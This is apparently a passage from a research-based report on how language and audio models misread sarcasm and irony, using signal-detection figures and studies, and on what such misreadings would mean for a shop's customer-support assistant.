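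Other comparisons also favour larger models. The system that misread "A truly charming publication" averaged 75.0 percent accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini but 65.3 percent with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The full GPT-4.1 reached 75.1 percent, so the gains from size had levelled off by GPT-4.1-mini. Yu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of a Llama model explained speakers' intentions better than the small version in 66 percent of comparisons.

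Some small models miss most sarcasm, while others often mistake sincere remarks for it. *MuVaC* (2026), a study of sarcasm in dialogue, compares small open models on sitcom lines. Kimi-VL caught only 16 percent of the sarcastic lines. Llama 3.1 8B caught 83 percent, but nearly half the lines it flagged were sincere. A company therefore can't tell from a low score on a sarcasm test which mistake to expect.

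Larger models are not always better at recognizing irony. Llama-3.3-70B is more than twice as large as Qwen3-32B but did worse on irony in all four PILAPS columns. Training text matters too. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had learned from about nine times as much text, scored higher than an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion. Qwen3-32B scored 50 percent on English dialogue and 85 percent on Chinese, a difference that size cannot explain.

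In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues had 211 students and several models rate sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. They then compared which sentences each group rated alike. Llama-3.2-3B's pattern for sarcastic sentences was unrelated to the students' pattern. Three Gemma models of 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, however, were about equally close to the students across the different kinds of sentence. The set contained only 20 sarcastic sentences, and the comparison used the models' ratings, not their hidden states.

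A company therefore has to test the particular model it plans to run. On the English dialogue in PILAPS, Gemini-3.5-Flash would misread 5 of every 100 ironic remarks, compared with 53 for Qwen3-8B. A shop might use both, with the stronger model answering customers and the cheaper one labeling their messages for the monthly satisfaction report. The assistant might then apologize to the refund customer while the report counts the same message as praise.

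## Why models see sarcasm that is not there

Suppose a customer has waited ten days for a refund that should have taken three, and has complained twice. The shop's assistant releases the stuck payment and confirms that the money has gone through. The customer writes, "Great, that was really helpful", and means it. The assistant replies, "I'm so sorry for this frustrating experience. Would you like to speak to a manager?"

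This false alarm is easy to make because the log contains a delay and two complaints, so the thanks seem out of place until the reader notices that the last step fixed the problem. The small model in *(RSA)²* also had trouble recognizing sincere remarks, and *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) reports that adding a speaker's tone of voice raised false alarms across models and languages. The most detailed evidence on large commercial models comes from Guo and colleagues, who rewrote the same stories many times to find out what makes a model call a remark ironic.

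### One remark, fourteen versions

The researchers took ten short stories from psychological research and wrote 14 versions of each, 140 in all. In every version of the opera story, Amy says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance," while the rest of the story changes.

| What changes | Versions of the opera story |
|---|---|
| How the show went | The audience applauds an excellent show; the show goes smoothly and gets polite applause; Cathy goes off key in one solo; both often sing off key and some people chuckle; Amy's voice cracks, Cathy trips over a prop and people boo |
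| Surface cues | Quotation marks around "superb"; a line break before the remark; "However" before the bad news |
| What people know or want | Cathy predicted a superb performance; both singers know they did badly; Amy is talking to Bob, who missed the show; the story adds that Bob knows nothing about how it went; Amy is talking to a strict director; the story adds that she doesn't want to be blamed |

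The variations in surface cues and knowledge all start from the story about the show with frequent off-key singing. Several of them test the accounts of irony described earlier. If irony means echoing someone's earlier thought, Cathy's prediction should make the remark more ironic. If irony requires the listener to see through an act, the remark should be less ironic when Amy says it to Bob. If she says it to the director, it becomes a lie.

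The researchers recruited 340 adult native speakers of Chinese online and got valid responses from 300, each of whom read 14 stories in Chinese. They also tested nine models on all 140 stories, running DeepSeek-V3.1 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of ten set-ups. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

People and models rated each story on five questions. The table shows how often their ratings, turned into yes-or-no answers, were correct.

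| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker really think the situation is good? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models did better on every question except the one about irony. Some of these percentages are less impressive than they look, because one answer was correct more often than the other. The speaker sincerely thinks the situation is good in only 20 of the 140 stories, so a program that always answered "no" to the second question would score 86 percent. A program that called every remark ironic would score 57 percent on the first question.

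### Intent-irony decoupling

The result is odd because the answers to the other questions should help a model judge irony. A reader who can tell that Amy wants the director to believe her has a good reason not to call her remark ironic. Guo and colleagues call the failure to make this connection "intent-irony decoupling".

The clearest case is the version in which Amy doesn't want to be blamed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' rating of whether she wants her listener to think well of the show rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models recognized the deception more clearly than people did, so their irony ratings should also have dropped sharply. But in the statistical analysis, the lie lowered people's irony ratings by 2.21 units and the models' by only about 0.83. Switching the listener to Bob or adding Cathy's prediction also changed people's irony judgments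 in the expected direction but had little effect on the models'.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models rely on a rule of thumb that positive words in a bad situation are ironic. Under that rule, it doesn't matter who is listening or what they know.

The ratings for the five versions of how the show went fit this explanation. People's average irony rating climbed gradually, from 0.09 for the excellent show to 0.85 for the one with booing. The models' average was already 0.38 for the smooth show with polite applause, then jumped to between 0.93 and 0.95 for the other three, so one bad solo raised it about as much as a disaster did. A refund that arrives a week late is also a mixed outcome, and a model that treats mixed outcomes like disasters is likely to mistake a customer's sincere thanks for sarcasm and apologize.

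The study probably doesn't count those high ratings for the show with one bad solo as errors, because its total of 80 stories scored as ironic fits a division that includes this version. But Amy sang well that night, and she may have been kindly including Cathy in the praise.

Surface cues also raised irony ratings. Quotation marks around "superb" had the largest effect, followed by "However" and then the line break. Quotation marks raised the models' ratings less than people's, mainly because the models' ratings were already near the top of the scale. A customer who puts quotation marks around "help" when thanking a shop is giving a real hint of sarcasm. A line break is a much weaker sign, since people press Enter in a chat for many reasons.

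### Where models draw the line

Two support agents can be equally good at reading customers and still make different mistakes, if one of them apologizes whenever there is any doubt. Signal detection theory separates these two things. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, it assumes that an observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the evidence is for the two kinds of case, here ironic and non-ironic remarks. The criterion, written c, is where the threshold lies between them. With H for the share of ironic remarks that the observer calls ironic, and FA for the share of other remarks that the observer calls ironic:

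d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A negative c means a tendency to answer "ironic".

| | Ironic remarks called ironic | Other remarks called ironic | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 38% | 1.42 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 67% | 2.07 | −1.46 |
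| Grok 4 | 99% | 67% | 1.81 | −1.34 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 68% | 1.76 | −1.36 |
| Grok 3 | 99% | 70% | 1.72 | −1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 | 99% | 72% | 1.67 | −1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 73% | 1.62 | −1.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 99% | 75% | 1.82 | −1.59 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 75% | 1.82 | −1.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 78% | 1.71 | −1.64 |

Every model caught almost all the irony but also called at least two-thirds of the other remarks ironic. The models differed little. The best and worst false alarm rates were about seven stories apart out of 60, and letting DeepSeek reason first didn't help. Differences in sensitivity are even less reliable, because one story can change the score a lot when a model catches nearly all the irony. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had the same false alarm rate, and one ironic remark that Grok missed is enough to explain why it scored 1.81 and Gemini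 scored 2.07.

Together, these figures suggest that models and people differ in their threshold, or criterion, for calling a remark ironic. If people kept their own sensitivity of 1.42 but moved their criterion to −1.4, they would call about 98 percent of ironic remarks and 75 percent of the others ironic, almost exactly as the models did. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can tell cases apart equally well but have very different criteria, and that they therefore need different fixes.

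On the other four questions, nearly all the models' criteria were positive, so the models were slow to agree that a speaker believed something good or wanted the listener to believe it. Guo and colleagues write that the models were just as aggressive on these questions, but their own figures show the reverse. The models are quick to call a positive remark ironic and slow to accept that the speaker means it, which a general tendency to say "yes" would not explain.

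### Most of the false alarms are not about sincere praise

The 70 percent false alarm rate doesn't transfer to customer messages, where it would make a model useless for reading thanks. The reported counts fit a scoring in which the 60 non-ironic stories consist of 20 where the situation is good and the speaker sincere, 20 where the listener doesn't know what happened, and 20 lies. On that scoring, a model that wrongly flagged all 20 sincere remarks and nothing else would have a false alarm rate of only 33 percent. So at least half of each model's false alarms must come from lies and from remarks to listeners who don't know what happened.

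The true share is probably much higher. When asked what the speaker believes, eight of the ten set-ups accepted at least 16 of the 20 sincere remarks as sincere. If they called at most four of these ironic, they must have called nearly all of the 40 other remarks ironic too. People accepted 85 percent of the sincere remarks, and the models accepted 65 to 95 percent, so models and people seem to be fairly close on plain, sincere praise.

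For a shop, many of these errors do little damage. A model that mistakes a customer's polite white lie for sarcasm has still correctly worked out that the customer is unhappy. Mixed situations such as the late refund are riskier, and only one version of each story in the study resembles the refund case.

### A lack of understanding or a different use of the word

Guo and colleagues argue that models simulate irony comprehension without the mental processes that people use. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the models could usually tell what the speaker believed and wanted but didn't use the word "irony" the way people did.

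The instructions may explain part of this. The researchers told the models that if a story shows a gap between the literal statement and the speaker's true attitude, the irony rating should be consistent with the ratings for belief and intent. A lie also has such a gap, so a model could reasonably take this instruction as a reason to give a lie a high irony rating. The researchers asked people to read each story carefully and answer the questions.

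Prompts can have large effects of this kind. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how 13 models' refusals changed with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. All 13 models refused more readily with a prompt that stressed refusing than with one that stressed answering, but prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on how well models told unsafe requests from safe ones. Refusing requests is a different task from detecting irony, but the result is a reason to be cautious about a threshold produced by a single prompt.

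People also take the shortcut that Guo and colleagues attribute to models. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* (Katsos and Kissine, 2025) describes an experiment in which a student does terribly in an exam, then leaves her friend David a message saying it went smoothly. David doesn't know how the exam went, so he has no reason to hear irony. Participants had to decide whether he would take the message as ironic. When the researchers hurried them, they tended to say yes, judging from what they knew themselves and ignoring what David knew. This mistake doesn't mean that they don't understand irony.

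A lower threshold alone doesn't explain everything either. It should make a model more likely to call any remark ironic, but it shouldn't make it rate lies as closer to irony than people do. The models rated the lie only slightly less ironic than the ironic remark, which suggests that they do treat lies and irony as more alike. This is the best evidence for Guo and colleagues' view, though ratings so close to the top of a scale are hard to compare.

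Some of the errors could have a simpler cause. The ten stories come from earlier published work, and the opera line also appears in *What’s behind a P600?*, an experiment with 20 students in Lyon. A model trained on these texts might associate the line with irony regardless of how the story was changed. The researchers didn't test this, and translating the stories into Chinese would have made it less likely.

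### How to tell the explanations apart

In one story that Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Lisa tells her friend Jill that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't say. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly for every story. It could make the inference but usually did not commit to it when asked the first question.

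They also checked that a better score didn't come from always giving the same answer. They rewrote the stories so that the speaker's words suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the story. Llama 2 70B had scored almost perfectly on the original question, but its answers were no different for stories that implied knowledge than for neutral ones. Its high score had probably come from a bias towards saying that people didn't know.

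The same approach would work for irony. Three explanations are possible: the models have a low threshold for saying "ironic", they use the word for any positive remark that the speaker doesn't believe, or they follow the clash rule without considering what the speaker is thinking. Each would produce a different pattern of results.

| Test | Low threshold | Broader use of the word | Clash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
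| Show the remark to Cathy and the remark to the director side by side, and ask which listener Amy expects to see through it | Right answer | Right answer | Guesses |
| Explain that a remark is ironic only if the speaker wants the listener to see that it is false | Little change | Stops calling lies ironic | Little change |
| Use a speaker who doesn't know that things have gone badly | Calls it ironic somewhat too often | Calls it sincere | Calls it ironic |

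The side-by-side question removes the threshold because the model has to choose one of the two. The test with the uninformed speaker is the most useful for customer service. The study had no such test, since the speakers in its bad situations always know what happened. A customer might write "Great, that was really helpful" without noticing that the refund went to an expired card. The situation is bad and the words are positive, but the thanks are sincere, and the right reply is to explain the problem.

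Researchers could also tell the models how common irony is in the set. If the models have a low threshold for calling a remark ironic, telling them that only one in ten is ironic should reduce false alarms of every kind. The researchers would need to measure the response carefully, though. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether texts came from a person or an AI, and gave them different base rates. Models with only pretraining adjusted their answers too little, while most versions with further training adjusted them too much.

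Some evidence suggests that models can recognize lies. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini-3.5-Flash chose the correct explanation from a list for every English question about deception and 95 percent of the Chinese ones. Together with the ratings of what Amy wants the director to think, this makes the broader use of the word the most likely main cause, with the wording of the prompt contributing somewhat, though nobody has run the tests that would confirm it.

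A company could run a version that never uses the word "irony". Bruntsch and Ruch did something like this with people, asking them to rate statements about what was going on in a story. They told one group to watch for irony and didn't mention it to the other, whose situation was closer to everyday life and to that of a chat assistant. A shop could use paired chats that end in the same words, like those suggested earlier for a company's own test set. Both chats would include a late refund and two complaints, but the refund would have arrived in only one. The shop would then count how often the assistant apologizes in each.

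## Sarcasm in spoken customer calls

Suppose the refund customer phones the shop instead of typing. After the third useless answer, the customer sighs and says, "Great, that was really helpful," slowly and in a flat voice. The sigh and the voice are evidence of sarcasm that the written words don't contain. Listeners get much of this evidence from prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, speed and pauses of speech.

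Whether a voice assistant has access to the caller's tone depends on how the company built it. In a cascade, a speech recognizer turns the call into text and a language model uses the text to decide what to do, so the model gets little more information about the caller's tone than a chat assistant would. Other assistants pass the sound itself to the model.

### What a transcript leaves out

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, measured how much is lost in transcription. The test has 183 call scenarios from 14 sectors, including shops, banks and emergency lines. Within each scenario, the caller's words stay the same and only the sound changes, usually in a way that should change what the assistant does. The cascade used for comparison transcribed calls with the speech recognizer Whisper. In 150 calls where the clue lay in the caller's delivery, hesitations or identity,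 the transcripts kept none of the added fillers and repetitions. They also lost 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. The refund customer's sigh would probably be lost too, leaving the same transcript as a happy caller's.

The loss of tone of voice in transcripts also affects reports. Mangla points out that speech-recognition companies offering a "sentiment" score for callers say in their documentation that they compute it from the transcript, so the score does not reflect how callers sound.

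A transcript can evidently convey tone, but only if it describes the tone well. A recognizer that adds tags for emotions and sounds made only a small difference to the cascade's decisions. But when Mangla gave a text-only model a full description of each caller's delivery, the model scored 0.76 out of 1 on the calls with an audible clue. None of the 28 systems that received the sound directly scored above 0.57 without help. The descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the audio, so they were more accurate than any real product could expect.

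### Hearing the tone and following the words

A model that receives audio may still rely on the words. In *Speech World Model*, Zhou, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave the speech model Voxtral a recording of someone saying, "Oh, brilliant. That is just what I needed right now." Voxtral concluded that the speaker was expressing gratitude. The researchers' own system detected heavy emphasis and a sigh, and classed the remark as an angry complaint. They chose the example to show their system at its best, but Voxtral mentioned an emotion in only about a tenth of its answers across their whole test.

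Other models also rely on the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on emotion, not sarcasm, and found that they failed to tell emotions apart when the voice and the words conflicted.

In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sarcasm detection by editing recordings. One version reduced the changes in pitch and loudness but kept the words. Another kept the pitch but made the words hard to recognize, and a third combined both edits. The table shows how often Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts audio, would give a random sarcastic clip a higher sarcasm score than a random sincere one. Guessing would give 0.50.

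| Version of the recording | English sitcom lines | Mandarin conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Words kept, tone flattened | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Tone kept, words obscured | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Tone flattened and words obscured | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Flattening the tone hurt performance somewhat, but obscuring the words hurt it much more. (Scores below 0.50 arise partly because the model gave low sarcasm scores to long unintelligible clips, and the sarcastic sitcom lines tended to be longer.) Once the words were gone, Qwen3-Omni labeled every clip sincere. The tone raised its sarcasm score on 75 percent of the Mandarin clips and 83 percent of the English ones, but the rise was nearly as large for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones, so it barely helped the model distinguish them.

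Even a model that recognizes sarcasm may not act on it. In one of Mangla's scenarios, a caller responds to a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on." The four leading systems all identified the sarcasm when asked about the audio, but they still started the warranty sign-up, as did the nine other systems that identified it. The test has only eight sarcastic calls, but the same thing often happened with resigned or confused callers. When the leading systems identified sarcasm or another of these quieter states, they acted on the caller's literal words 52 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for panic, gasping and grief.

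A voice assistant must also get its own tone right. The scoring guide in *ParaS2S* (2025), a test of spoken replies, gives full marks for reassuring a sarcastic speaker or asking what is wrong, and for thanking a sincere speaker. A reply with the right words in an unsuitable tone of voice loses a point.

### How tone causes false alarms

*When Models Hear What They Expect* tested Qwen3-Omni and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,202 clips from English sitcoms and 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. The researchers gave the models the transcript of each clip and compared their answers with and without the recording.

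In the paper's detailed results, audio mostly made the models more likely to label clips sarcastic, which raised false alarms but also reduced missed sarcasm. For Qwen3-Omni in English, false alarms rose by 9.8 percent of all clips and misses fell by 7.5 percent of all clips. In Mandarin, false alarms rose by 8.6 percent and misses fell by 9.7 percent. The smaller model shifted the same way in Mandarin and barely changed in English. The paper's abstract is more one-sided, reporting that audio raised false alarms without catching more sarcasm.

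That trade looks fair only because half of the clips are sarcastic. If 10 of every 100 remarks by callers were sarcastic, the English figures would mean one or two more sarcastic remarks caught and about 18 more false alarms.

The researchers then found that the sincere clips the models got wrong differed only modestly from other sincere ones. The differences followed a pattern, but it did not match how sarcasm sounded in the same recordings.

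| | How sarcastic clips differed from sincere ones | How sincere clips that caused false alarms differed from other sincere ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | Lower pitch, louder peaks, longer | Higher and more varied pitch, more pauses |
| Mandarin | Longer, more pausing in total, more rises and falls in pitch | Higher pitch overall, more uneven pauses |

The researchers call this a stereotype of expressive speech. Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning suggests how it leads to errors. For the sincere line "You had no relationship!!", the model described the delivery as playful and exaggerated and concluded that it contradicted the serious words. This is a spoken version of the clash rule that text models seem to follow.

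To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, the researchers took other sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by about 9 percent and lengthened existing pauses, staying within the range of natural speech. The models then classified 34 to 61 percent of the English clips and 19 to 41 percent of the Mandarin clips as sarcastic, depending on the model and the type of audio. The editing slightly reduced the sound quality, which may explain a few of the errors. But making the opposite edit to sincere clips that the models had misclassified as sarcastic corrected 30 to 56 percent of those errors.

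The same edits had less effect on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, changing its answer on 5 to 17 percent of clips. When the researchers based the edits on Gemini's own false alarms, the rate of changed answers for English speech without a transcript rose by a further 21 percentage points, so Gemini's false alarms have partly different triggers. Adding the recording to the transcript also raised its false alarm rate by 13 percentage points in English and 5 in Mandarin.

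For the shop, the risk is greatest with callers who are relieved or excited. A customer whose refund has finally arrived may say "Great, that was really helpful!" in a high voice, pausing for breath, and get an apology because the model mistakes the thanks for sarcasm. A tired customer with a low, flat voice fits the stereotype less well. However, both collections contain recordings of television performers, and nobody has shown that callers sound like them.

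### Why another study found audio so useful

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same two collections and found that audio was the strongest single input, ahead of text and video. This finding is compatible with the evidence that models use tone badly, although the two seem to conflict.

The strongest result for audio came from a classifier trained on labeled clips, using sound features extracted with Qwen2-Audio. It reached an F1 of 75.3 in Chinese and 66.8 in English. Such training can teach a classifier what sarcasm sounds like in one particular collection, while an untrained model has to rely on what it already associates with sarcasm. Without training on labeled clips, Qwen2.5-Omni did better with audio than with text in English (58.6 against 53.9), but worse in Chinese (56.3 against 58.4).

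These models can transcribe speech, so audio also gives them the words. A high score from audio alone therefore doesn't show that they relied on tone. A trained classifier may not even need the speech, because it could learn to use clip length instead. In the sitcom clips that Sun and colleagues used, sarcastic lines lasted 5.8 seconds on average and sincere ones 4.5, and clip length alone separated them with a score of 0.66 on the scale in the table above.

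Audience laughter could be another factor. *When Models Hear What They Expect* removed laughter and noise from its clips, while Li, Gao and colleagues describe no such step. Removing them generally lowered F1 when the models had only audio, most of all in English, so some of the useful signal may have come from the audience, which a customer call doesn't have.

An average score can hide a change in the type of error. On the 406 Chinese test clips, adding audio to the transcript let Qwen2.5-Omni detect 34 sarcastic lines that it had missed, but also caused 43 new false alarms. On the 181 English clips, it detected 23 more sarcastic lines and raised 11 new false alarms. The Chinese result agrees closely with the later study. In English, the new detections outnumbered the new false alarms, at least on clips where half the lines are sarcastic.

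### What people listen for

People vary in how they hear sarcasm, but on average they respond to different cues than Qwen3-Omni does. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) used a speech generator to produce 24 neutral English sentences, each in all eight combinations of fast or slow speech, flat or varied pitch, and loud or soft volume. Sixty-six people and Qwen3-Omni rated each clip for sarcasm from 1 to 5. The table shows how much each cue raised the rating.

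| Cue | People | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Slow speech | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Flat pitch | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Loud voice | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The only statistically significant effects were those of loudness on people's ratings and slow speech on the model's. Across all the clips, the model's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's. The model's tendency to rate slow speech as sarcastic fits its false alarms from lengthened pauses, since a longer pause also slows a sentence down.

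The effects are small, at most a third of a point, and individual listeners agreed poorly with one another. Many were not native English speakers, and they heard a single synthetic voice without context, so the study is weak evidence of how well people understand real callers. Still, it gives companies a reason not to assume that a model will respond to the same features of a voice as their support staff do. For example, a model might rate an older customer who simply speaks slowly as more sarcastic than a person would.

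### Sarcasm that can't be heard

Some sarcasm leaves little trace in the voice. For *ProSarc*, Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only sound, then took the 50 sitcom clips it was least sure about. Two people judged the clips from the audio, and a third watched the video. In 12 clips, both listeners heard a sincere remark while the viewer saw sarcasm, often from a facial cue such as a polite smile or pursed lips.

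Twelve of 50 is probably too high an estimate for speech in general. These were the hardest clips, and the viewer, who had to mark where the sarcasm began and ended, found sarcasm in all 50. The detector also did worse outside scripted comedy, classifying 73 percent of sitcom clips correctly but only 64 percent of podcast clips, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary callers may be more like podcast speakers than sitcom characters.

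A support agent can't see the caller's face either, but does know what has happened in the call. Tepperman and Traum (2006) found in *yeah right* that prosody alone was not enough to detect sarcasm in spoken dialogue. Their system matched a human annotator by using context and the spectral qualities of the voice, meaning how the voice's energy is spread across frequencies. If the refund customer says "Great, that was really helpful" in an ordinary polite voice after three useless answers, those answers are the best evidence of sarcasm.

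## What happens in a customer conversation when sarcasm is misread

A support assistant decides from a single message what to reply, whether the case is finished, and whether a person needs to take over. If all three decisions depend on the same reading of "Great, that was really helpful", one misreading affects the whole conversation. The two refund chats below are hypothetical examples of how that could happen, inferred from how such an assistant might work.

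### A missed complaint, step by step

The assistant takes the customer's sarcastic message as thanks and replies, "You're welcome! Is there anything else I can do for you today?" The customer can still answer "Yes, my refund", in which case the mistake has lengthened the conversation by one exchange.

Closing the case does more damage. Suppose the shop closes a case when the customer says thanks or doesn't reply for a day. The sarcastic message meets the first condition, and a customer who has given up soon meets the second. The shop's records then show a finished case with no refund.

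The same misreading also prevents a hand-over if the assistant passes chats to staff only when the customer asks for a person or seems unhappy. This customer hasn't asked, and the assistant thinks they are pleased. A hand-over might not have solved everything either, since McGraw found that people in customer service tend to give humorous complaints a lower priority.

The harm from the mistake depends on what the customer does next. A plain "No, I still don't have my refund" is easy to read and lets the assistant correct its mistake. A second sarcastic message, such as "You're welcome? For what?", at least repeats the assistant's own words, which is a strong cue. The worst outcome is that the customer leaves and starts a new chat the next day. Unless the software loads the old case, the new chat has no record of the three menus. If it does load the case, the record lists the problem as solved.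 Either way, the assistant has less reason to think that its earlier answers were useless, so closing the first case wrongly makes the next sarcastic message harder to catch.

### A false alarm, step by step

An assistant can also mistake sincere thanks for sarcasm. For example, a customer might write to say thanks because a late refund has just arrived. The assistant apologizes, keeps the case open and passes the chat to a human agent. The agent sees in the log that the shop has paid the refund and asks what is still wrong, and the customer replies that nothing is. The shop has lost a few minutes of staff time and made a satisfied customer explain a thank-you. If the assistant can issue payments, it might also send the refund twice.

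A shop can notice false alarms more easily than missed sarcasm. The invented detector in the first table caught 8 of the 10 sarcastic messages in a set of 100 and raised 8 false alarms. Suppose the assistant hands every flagged chat to staff and closes the rest. Staff receive 16 chats, half of them from happy customers, and will probably complain. The assistant closes the other 84, 2 of them wrongly, so a manager checking closed cases at random would find about one mistake in every 42. A shop that adjusts its detector in response to staff complaints may therefore make it less sensitive and close more cases wrongly without knowing it.

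### What models write back

Most irony tests have a model pick a label or an explanation, but a customer sees only the reply. Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, tested replies directly, using 85 of the short stories by Hu and colleagues. Twenty-five of the stories end in an ironic remark, and the others end in an indirect request, a metaphor or a remark that openly breaks a rule of conversation.

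For each story, GPT-4 wrote two reference replies, one to a speaker who states the real meaning plainly and one to a speaker who means the words literally. In the refund chat, the first would be a reply to "You haven't helped me at all" and the second a reply to "Thanks, that solved it." Five open models then each replied to the original remark in one sentence, and GPT-4 judged which reference each reply was closer to.

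On average, the models' replies were closer to the right reference only 50 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They did best on indirect requests and worse than chance on remarks that break a rule. They did better on average when they only had to choose between the real meaning and the literal one.

The scores don't mean that half of the replies were literal, because a vague reply has to count as closer to one reference or the other, and the line between the two can be thin. In one story, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read this summer, and Kelly says she has a million on her list. "That sounds like a great plan" counts as understanding her, while "That's quite an ambitious reading list" counts as taking her literally, although many people would say the second to a friend who was obviously exaggerating. The models (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B)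 were also small or old even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about an assistant built on a leading model today.

In *Understanding ironic utterances* (Wen and Tian, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, a somewhat newer model, also had significant difficulty with verbal irony, the kind that customers use. The model and the human participants both had perfect scores on situational irony, where events turn out contrary to expectation, and on irony in pictures. Wen and Tian found that the model relied mainly on Grice's maxim of quality and on inferences about the relationship between the speakers. In a support chat, applying the maxim requires knowing that the refund failed, and there is little to infer from the relationship because the customer and the assistant usually have none outside the chat.

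### A correct label and a literal reply

Even when a model labels the refund customer's message "sarcastic," the shop's chatbot may still reply "You're welcome!" The simplest reason is that the label may never reach the model that writes the reply, because a shop can use one model to label messages for its reports and another to talk to customers.

Answering a multiple-choice question about a remark and replying to the remark are different tasks, even for the same model. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format helps because the model can compare the possible answers. A model that writes a reply has to generate the other reading itself. They also suggest that indirect requests were easiest because the replies to them are conventional. If that is right, the refund customer's sarcastic praise would be harder to answer well, because the conventional reply to praise is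 "You're welcome!"

A label also leaves out most of what a good reply needs. Yerukola and colleagues gave the models increasing amounts of help:

- When Mistral had to spell out the speaker's intention before replying, 60 percent of its replies fitted the real meaning.
- Telling the models that the speaker was being ironic helped slightly.
- Telling them what the speaker really meant helped more.
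- With both the real meaning and the type of language in the prompt, Mistral reached 75 percent, the best result.

Knowing that a customer is being sarcastic is much less useful to a shop than knowing that the customer still wants the refund and is tired of the menu. An assistant that detects only the sarcasm might reply, "I'm sorry you're frustrated! Is there anything else I can help with?" and leave the refund undone.

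But a quarter of Mistral's replies were closer to the literal reference even when the prompt contained the right answer, so part of the difficulty is using the meaning. Kwon's small models similarly represented what a sender wanted but often didn't act on it.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied how people judge replies to implied meaning in general. They wrote 30 messages, each of which indirectly asked for information, indirectly asked for guidance, or expressed a feeling. A person sharing a feeling wants acknowledgment first, while a person who is stuck wants the next step.

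In the first experiment, 51 people sorted the messages, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the most common human answer for each message. GPT-4o matched it on 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 7B on 15. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, the number expected from guessing. The people agreed with one another only moderately, so some mismatches are on messages that they also found unclear.

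In the second experiment, 84 people rated replies on a five-point scale. Some replies came from an ordinary prompt, and others from a prompt that also briefly described the kind of message and what its writer was trying to do. The description raised ratings for relevance and quality, by about a third of a point each when the message expressed a feeling. In a third experiment, 29 people saw ten pairs of replies side by side and preferred the reply written with the description 67.6 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen pairs whose replies had received sharply different ratings earlier, so the figure doesn't show how often people would prefer such replies in general.

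Mistral's labels matched people's on barely half of the messages, yet its replies were among the highest rated, which shows that labeling and replying are only loosely connected. People may have rated replies highly for being pleasant and clear, whether or not the model had identified the kind of message it was answering. Sarcasm was not tested specifically, and a pleasant reply to a sarcastic message can be the wrong one.

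The refund customer's message is also hard to place in a single category, because the customer is expressing a feeling and still wants something done. Hota and Jokinen resolved mixed messages by asking what a helpful assistant should do first. Here that would probably be a short apology, followed at once by the refund.

### Instructions the customer doesn't mean

Many assistants can now change an address, issue a refund or close an account. If the refund customer, after the third menu, writes, "Sure, just cancel my whole account then," an assistant that takes this literally may close the account.

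A detector that looks for praise in a bad situation would find nothing here, because the sentence contains no praise. The sentence is a valid request, and some angry customers who write it do want to leave. The word "then" ties the request to the assistant's last message, so its meaning depends on that message. After another useless menu, the sentence probably means "this is hopeless". If the assistant has just explained that closing the account is the only way to stop a monthly charge, the customer probably does want to close it.

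This example is invented, and its consequences are inferred. In the closest tested case, Mangla's warranty call, every system that identified the caller's sarcasm still started the sign-up.

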